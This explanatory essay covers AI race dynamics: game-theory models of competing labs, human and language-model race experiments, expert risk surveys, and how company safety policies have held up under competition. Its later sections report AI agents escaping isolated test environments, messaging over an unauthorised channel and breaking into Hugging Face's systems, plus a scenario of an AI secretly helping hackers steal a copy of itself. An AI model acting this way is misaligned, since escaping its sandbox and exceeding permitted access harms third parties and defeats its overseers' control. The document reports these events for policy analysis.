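*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety work raises a capability threshold at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced company passes it, both face a yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β (beta) with its rival's.

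For illustration, suppose the companies discount future profits at 15% a year, α is 0.20, β is 0.10, *g* is 0.5 and the hazard is constant above the threshold. If both companies pace themselves by staying exactly on the threshold, they advance at half speed and their profits grow 5% a year. For every dollar a company now earns in a year, its future profits are worth

1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = $10.

If both race, profits grow 10% a year, and the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

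1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + hazard).

Joint racing is worth $12.50 at a hazard of 0.03 a year and $7.70 at 0.08. Pacing is better for both companies if the hazard is above 0.05 a year.

When the hazard is below 0.05, both companies are better off racing than if both kept to the safe speed, so they don't have a collective-action problem. At a hazard of 0.03, there is a 26% chance of disaster within ten years, yet a rule holding both to the safe speed would cost each a fifth of its value. Their interests conflict with the public's because the only harm they count from a disaster is their own lost profits. A chief executive in this position who says "we would stop if the others did" is not telling the truth, unless he also cares about the people a disaster would harm.

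When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.10, either pacing or racing can last. The table shows each company's value at a hazard of 0.08 if both chose a speed now and could never change it, with A's value first.

| Hazard of 0.08 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 4.3, 12.5 |
| **A races** | 12.5, 4.3 | 7.7, 7.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both would race. But if B can see A speed up and immediately does the same, A gets 7.7 by racing, less than the 10 it gets by pacing. The threat of a race therefore deters both of them from racing.

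The same companies can also get stuck in a race that neither wants. If A expects B to race whatever happens, slowing down doesn't make A safe, because B's technology will pass the threshold anyway. A would fall behind and be worth 4.3. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a company with a small lead keeps to the safe speed until its rival catches up, then races. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

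The two limits, 0.05 and 0.10, equal the annual profit growth a company loses by slowing down. If both companies slow to the safe speed, each loses (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 5 percentage points. If only one slows down, it loses (1 − *g*)α, or 10 points, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits at the full rate. Above a hazard of 0.10, constant racing can't last, because a company slightly in the lead would rather slow down and stay safe until its rival catches up.

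Faster safety work lowers both limits, because a company that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth.

| Speed of safety work (*g*) | Pacing can't last below a hazard of | Constant racing can't last above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Waiting too long to pause can make cooperation impossible, because AI that is already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause while profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.08, both companies would do better to keep racing than to pause together if safety work would need more than about 2.3 years to catch up.

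Companies can also hide their progress, since they use new models internally before they release them. A company that secretly races builds up a lead before its rival can respond. At a hazard of 0.08, pacing still holds if the lag between development and release is under about eight years, which is longer than a normal delay. At 0.055, pacing fails if the lag is more than about a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

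### Why does information help in one model and hurt in another?

In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice. A team that discovers a close rival can use this knowledge only to compete harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies see each other's progress continuously, so each can punish the other for speeding up. Two companies may therefore keep to the safe speed even when they are exactly level, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model when capabilities are public.

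An inspection to check that a company isn't exceeding an agreed speed would probably also reveal its position in the race, for example that it is only a month behind the leader. Revealing this would be dangerous if the competitors had no agreement, or if they could win before anyone had time to respond. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting only whether the company has kept to the limit, much as a breath test can show that a driver is over the limit without giving the exact reading.

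### Would a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the incentive to race when the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts all competitors equally.

Suppose the winner can expect to gain 10, and the risk of disaster gives every company an expected loss of 20, whoever wins. Winning is then worth −10, so each company would be better off if nobody built the AI. But a company that is sure its rival will go ahead races, because losing is worth −20. If the expected loss from disaster were 200, winning would be worth −190 and losing −200, so racing would still be better by 10. The size of the loss doesn't affect the choice because no company can reduce it by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however,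 holding back can persuade the rival to hold back too, and then the disaster doesn't happen.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that companies may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, even when they expect it to do more harm than good. In their model, this happens when the number of companies exceeds a critical size. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, that companies may call for regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Someone who keeps building AI can therefore be sincere in warning about it.

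### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much competition speeds up a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, the work of making models more powerful. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stood to gain. One company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and a year's head start on a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by about 2.5.

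In Gan's model, when the companies race, each uses half of its computing power for capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that maximises their joint profits, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, or 4.1% if every company also raises its safety share from 5% to 25%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is a measurement.

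The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, nearly stopping it. The takeoff still finishes because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes it nearly 3,000 times as large after 69 months. It is hard to see who would pay for those chips while models barely improved. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

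A racing company accepts more hazard than a common rule would allow because it gains from getting ahead and bears only a third of the loss that its speed inflicts on the industry. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to the company because it gets its money sooner, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. It therefore keeps speeding up until a month saved adds three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, to the accumulated hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards). Under a common rule, no company gains a head start and the industry counts the whole loss, so it stops speeding up when a month saved adds 0.25%.

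Gan removed the contest for the prize and the uncounted harm in turn, to see how much each contributes.

| What still pushes companies to hurry | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted harm | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted harm only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies are first made to count all the harm, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and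 the uncounted harm becomes the larger cause.

These shares depend on Gan's assumption, rather than a finding, that companies spend half of their computing power on capability research. He then calculated how strongly the market must reward a head start to make them do so. The share attributed to competition is therefore whatever the other causes can't explain.

### Why does one company's restraint achieve so little?

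If one of Gan's three companies adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the change in the careful company's own research. Each company produces a third of the hazard, so the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't respond.

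In Gan's model, rivals respond to a company's small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is smaller. With three companies, the dividing line is a prize three times the value of each company's remaining business, which is exactly what Gan assumes. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a company that convincingly commits itself to more safety can slow its rivals, and everyone may benefit.

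Companies would also offset part of an improvement in safety research by going faster. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once companies sped up. Forcing every company to spend 25% on safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the risk only to about 54%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to slow the race.

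### Could companies slow down by publishing everything?

Gan finds that if each company published its capability findings immediately, companies would slow to the common rule's pace without any rule. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. A company that did more research would bring every company's finish forward and get only a third of the benefit of its own work. It also counts only a third of the harm, so it would weigh the benefit of speed against the harm exactly as the industry would.

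Real publication would fall well short of this. A company that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and some research would stay private. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings. The only danger in his model is that AI escapes its developers' control, but publishing everything could also help people who want to do harm with AI. The policy might therefore be worse overall even if it ended the race.

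### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

In Gan's calculation, two companies would take nearly 28 months to finish, with a 53% risk, while four or five would finish in under 15 months, with an 81% risk. This assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard, individual companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

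Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors hold an industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the number of companies. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that when there are few competitors, extra resources can let them work on safety as well as new capabilities. In that case, restricting the chip supply could make AI more dangerous.

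Merging companies would reduce the pressure to race in most of these models, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend it for that reason. But a merger could also concentrate power further, and none of the models includes that harm in its payoffs.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Whether racing pays depends heavily on the reward for being first. If a head start counted half as much in Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. In Armstrong's model, full safety is the best choice when enmity is zero, unless capability hardly matters. Investors could push a company toward racing or away from it, depending on whether they expect one winner to take the whole market or customers to switch to whichever model is best next year.

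For slowing down to be worthwhile, it must also improve safety. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same rate however fast AI develops. But if safety researchers needed stronger models to make progress, a pause would delay their work too. Gan found that if safety knowledge did not grow at all, a slower takeoff would only expose people to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

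Gan's calculation fails under some assumptions its critics might prefer. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for a head start makes all three companies settle on a 50% research share. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure. The calculation also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the companies would then race faster than Gan assumed even without a prize. Many published estimates of the danger are lower than that, though most don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Finally, the calculation fails if a year's pause for safety work at the start would still leave a risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from running models rather than training stronger ones.

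All these models also assume that competitors agree about the danger. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, A believes the hazard is 0.08 while B believes it is 0.03. A would keep to the safe speed if B did. But B expects at least 12.5 from racing, whatever A does, and only 10 from pacing, so B will race even if A is right about the danger and an inspector checks both companies every day.

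## What do race experiments and expert estimates tell us?

The formal models assume that companies work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Real people may copy a rival without working this out, or stay careful when racing would benefit them more. Researchers have begun to test how people behave by having them, and more recently language models, play simplified AI races. Others have asked experts how likely a catastrophe is.

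### An AI race played for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development simultaneously, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for the last round. Races lasted about nine rounds on average.

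The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. That chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who won after choosing Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

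The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in points, from a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But a player can take the whole prize from a careful rival with a single Unsafe choice, which adds little danger even in the 90% group, so the temptation to get slightly ahead is almost the same in all three groups.

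### What the researchers predicted, and what people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and measured that attitude beforehand by asking each player to pick one of six gambles.

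Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 338 participants' choices from the second round on. People in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose it.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower danger may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers could not distinguish the difference between the groups from chance.

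The rules of this game made one Unsafe choice attractive at every level of risk, so even a player who calculated carefully might have behaved much the same in the 60% and 90% groups. The results therefore don't show that people in a race ignore danger.

### Do people follow a reckless rival?

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so, as we would expect in a race to the bottom. In one version of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

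The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this finding. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. A simpler analysis that combined these situations found no clear effect of position.

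Both findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not predicted them and found them by searching the data, which can turn up patterns that are only luck. If someone tests 20 unrelated patterns and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The opponent's influence easily met this 5% standard in the main analysis. In the type of analysis that the researchers had preregistered, however, both findings narrowly missed it, since chance alone would produce an effect as large as the opponent's 5.7% of the time and one as large as that of position 6.4% of the time.

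The researchers also didn't control what each player's opponent did. Two players influence each other throughout a race, so an opponent's Unsafe choice in round four may be a reply to the player's own choice in round three. A stronger test would assign the opponent's moves at random and see whether players still followed them.

A bigger limitation is that every participant had a rival. The experiment varied the danger but not the competition, so it can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without competition. A comparison group could have worked alone towards a fixed target for the same prize. If that group had also chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, competition would not explain the figure.

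### Why a private setback is not a shared catastrophe

In this game, only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, and it harmed no one else. A player who was behind therefore risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up. Trailing AI companies may not have the same reason to gamble, because a company in second place can also cause an accident.

In a shared catastrophe, part of the harm from each reckless choice falls on others, like the waste in Alexander's lake. A player can then be tempted to take a risk that would not be worth taking if they bore the whole loss.

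But a shared danger also gives each player a reason to care what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies may hold back because each knows that racing would lead the other to race too, endangering both. Players in the experiment had less reason to hold back, because a rival's recklessness could deprive them of the prize but could never cause them a setback. People in an experiment on private risk could therefore seem either more or less careful than they would be with a catastrophe at stake.

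The stakes were also small. Each participant could earn a bonus of at most £5, and people may gamble more freely with £5 than with a company. The heads of AI companies are also unusual, and some may have got where they are by taking risks that most people would refuse.

### Language models in the same race

Companies already let AI systems make some decisions for them, so how these systems behave in a race is starting to matter in practice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player game. Its co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, so the study is not independent of the human experiment.

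| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, another version of Gemini, came between the other two. People varied much more among themselves than most of the models did. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play. People's races appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

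An average can also hide how a player responds to danger. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People, whose average was higher, barely changed their behaviour between the 60% and 90% groups.

When the researchers changed the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that lets AI agents make its decisions could therefore largely choose how recklessly they race. Competitive pressure would still matter, but it would act on the people who write the instructions.

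It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new positions after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The researchers also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the game in different stories. The story changed Qwen's choices by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but made no difference when Q did. Which letter stood for Safe would not affect the choices of a player that understood the game. The larger models may understand it better, but sensible-looking moves are weak evidence that they do.

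Pham and colleagues also ran races with more than two companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. However, the payoffs also changed with that number, so these races don't cleanly test whether crowded races are more dangerous.

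The same study compares people's choices with an evolutionary model of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han had built, in which imagined players gradually adopt whichever strategies earn the most. According to Pham and colleagues, the standard version of the model predicts that players will choose Unsafe about 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model comes closer to these results only if its players hardly notice which strategies earn more and often switch at random. This is a reason not to treat the equilibrium of any race model as a forecast of what people will do.

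### What tabletop exercises add

Unlike these experiments, tabletop exercises usually let players talk to each other, sign agreements and ask a government to step in. The players act as leaders of governments and AI companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) discuss games of this kind in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

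Players in facilitated exercises can make moves that a game with only two options rules out, such as merging or striking a secret deal. These exercises are much less useful for measuring how often rivals race, because each session unfolds differently and the facilitator's beliefs about AI help determine which choices end badly. For example, a facilitator who thinks haste causes disasters will tend to run games in which hasty players meet with disaster.

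### What 272 experts said

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

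One of the 24 risks in the study was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to release AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts judged the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

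The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity rating of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
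| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

These chances can't be added together because the risks overlap. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone build a weapon, the same disaster could count under three of the headings.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study, while the figure for power centralisation stayed at 11%. The experts apparently saw racing as easier to fix than the concentration of power. But it is disputed whether rivals would make those efforts while competing, so the 7% can't be used as a forecast.

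### How much weight can the 16.6% bear?

The study used "catastrophic" broadly, to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights or democracy on a global scale. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and it was far from the end of civilisation. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could therefore have given a high estimate.

The panel's other answers also suggest some caution. Even with the extra efforts, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting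 do. Forecasting tournaments have given probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse event, with around 800 million deaths.

The experts also disagreed more than the average suggests. The study gives a range of 12.0% to 21.6% for the uncertainty in the 16.6% average, but individual answers were further apart. If all 68 experts answered, a range that wide implies a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, some experts must have given figures far above 17%, and probably most gave lower ones. Saeri and colleagues found that experts' sharpest disagreement about severity was over how much probability to put on catastrophe, and that three rounds of reading each other's reasons did not resolve it.

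The five-year limit leaves out the slower dangers. Someone who expects people to lose their influence gradually over 40 years could give a low figure for 2030 and still be very worried.

### What a scenario's numbers rest on

Gan's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race came from the AI Futures Project. It is a different kind of estimate because it depends on a detailed story about how AI develops. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows how much such a story has to assume.

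In this scenario, three American companies are a month apart in early 2027, and a Chinese company is more than six months behind them. Some executives want more time to fix their models, but those who want revenue and investment win the argument. Four hospital patients then die because an AI system removed a safety check to make some software run faster. NeuroMorph, the company responsible, withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. It can't rule out that the next model is hiding its faults better, but uses that model internally because a rival is pulling ahead.

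Competition clearly drives those decisions. But the disaster that threatens later also requires an AI system that secretly works against its developers and helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The American government does impose a limit when the president orders a company to shut down its most capable AI despite the risk of losing the race to China, but by then copies exist elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project says it kept the year 2027 to make the story comparable with an earlier one, although 2027 is not its median forecast for superhuman AI. It thinks takeoff speed matters more than the date. A reader who expects slower progress, or AI that is easier to align, would have good reason to put the danger well below 75%. The figure is useful for working out what would follow if it were right, as Gan did.

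### Why reasonable estimates end up so far apart

When an argument has several links, small disagreements about each one compound into a larger disagreement about the conclusion. The case for catastrophe has four links, and each probability below assumes that the earlier links have held. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Link | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening a limit brings an advantage | 65% | 80% | 95% |
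| Rivals follow | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Nobody imposes a common rule | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| The harm lasts | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| **All four** | **4%** | **13%** | **33%** |

The middle column gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 13%. Lowering every number by 15 percentage points gives 4%, and raising every number by the same amount gives 33%. Two people who disagree only modestly about each link could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight. Their differences are likely to add up rather than cancel out, because someone who thinks a head start is worth a great deal will probably also expect rivals to copy it and governments to resist a common rule.

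The 13% is close to the Delphi panel's 16.6% only by coincidence. The panel considered catastrophes by 2030, including expensive ones from which the world would recover, while the four links lead to lasting harm at any date.

Better evidence could reduce the uncertainty about some of these links. For the first link, researchers could track what happens to a company's customers and funding when it delays a release for safety reasons and its rivals don't. For the second, they could repeat the race experiment, assigning rivals' moves at random and adding a group that faces no rival. Companies' internal records would also help if they showed whether a company was already planning to drop a safety rule before a competitor dropped a similar one. For the third, experiments could let players agree on a limit and pay for inspections, and the history of earlier technologies shows how often real governments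 have done so.

The last link affects the total most. Raising only that link from 40% to 55% takes the total from 13% to 18%, while raising only the first from 80% to 95% takes it to 16%. The last link is also the hardest to study, because nobody can observe a permanent loss of human influence before it happens. The closest evidence comes from smaller failures, especially how often people restored a safeguard after an accident while their rivals were still racing.

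## Have AI companies and their investors kept limits under competition?

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. At first, no law required these policies or stopped a company from breaking or rewriting them. The policies therefore show how well limits survive when only the companies enforce them.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

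Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

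Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and considered the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list alone. The company blames a collective-action problem, arguing that if one developer paused to make its systems safe while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral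 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It had found the capability thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models may also be impossible for a single company to implement. The research organisation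 RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Competition made it harder for Anthropic to wait until somebody solved these problems, which a company with no competitors would also have faced. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, as in the assurance game.

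The pledge was also never as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Mowshowitz complained that the company was giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it change the policy openly rather than break a promise later.

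### Limits that depend on rivals

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, which now depend on its position in the race.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
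| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No row covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger in that situation, and it is also when the public would most want a limit to hold. The second row contains a written version of "we would stop if the others did", but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive rival could release Anthropic from the promise.

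In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It kept the appendix on competitors in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Other companies' policies already took rivals into account. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework, published the same month, the test was whether a model would "uniquely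 enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that already existed elsewhere counted for less.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If one model already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a second company prevents little harm by withholding a similar model. But small additions to the risk accumulate. Suppose the first release raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, and each later one adds 0.2 percentage points. Every later company can truthfully say it made little difference, yet ten of them together add as much risk as the first. One careless release could also let several companies loosen their rules at once.

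### Why did OpenAI stop training?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

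OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run. It had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

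OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Later that month, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident, and announced this on 23 October.

By then, OpenAI had barred internet access and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself had decided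 when to stop training and when it was safe to restart.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled a planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Exame. After incidents of its own, Anthropic had announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic's agents had taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests.

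Both companies stopped, so competitive pressure does not always win. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. But continuing would have hurt the companies too. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a model that ignores the boundaries of its task is a poor product. The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies respond to accidents the public can trace to them than that they will hold back over a danger nobody has yet seen.

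### From calls for restraint to a six-week delay

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development enough to manage its risks. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that industry and democratic governments set the pace together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

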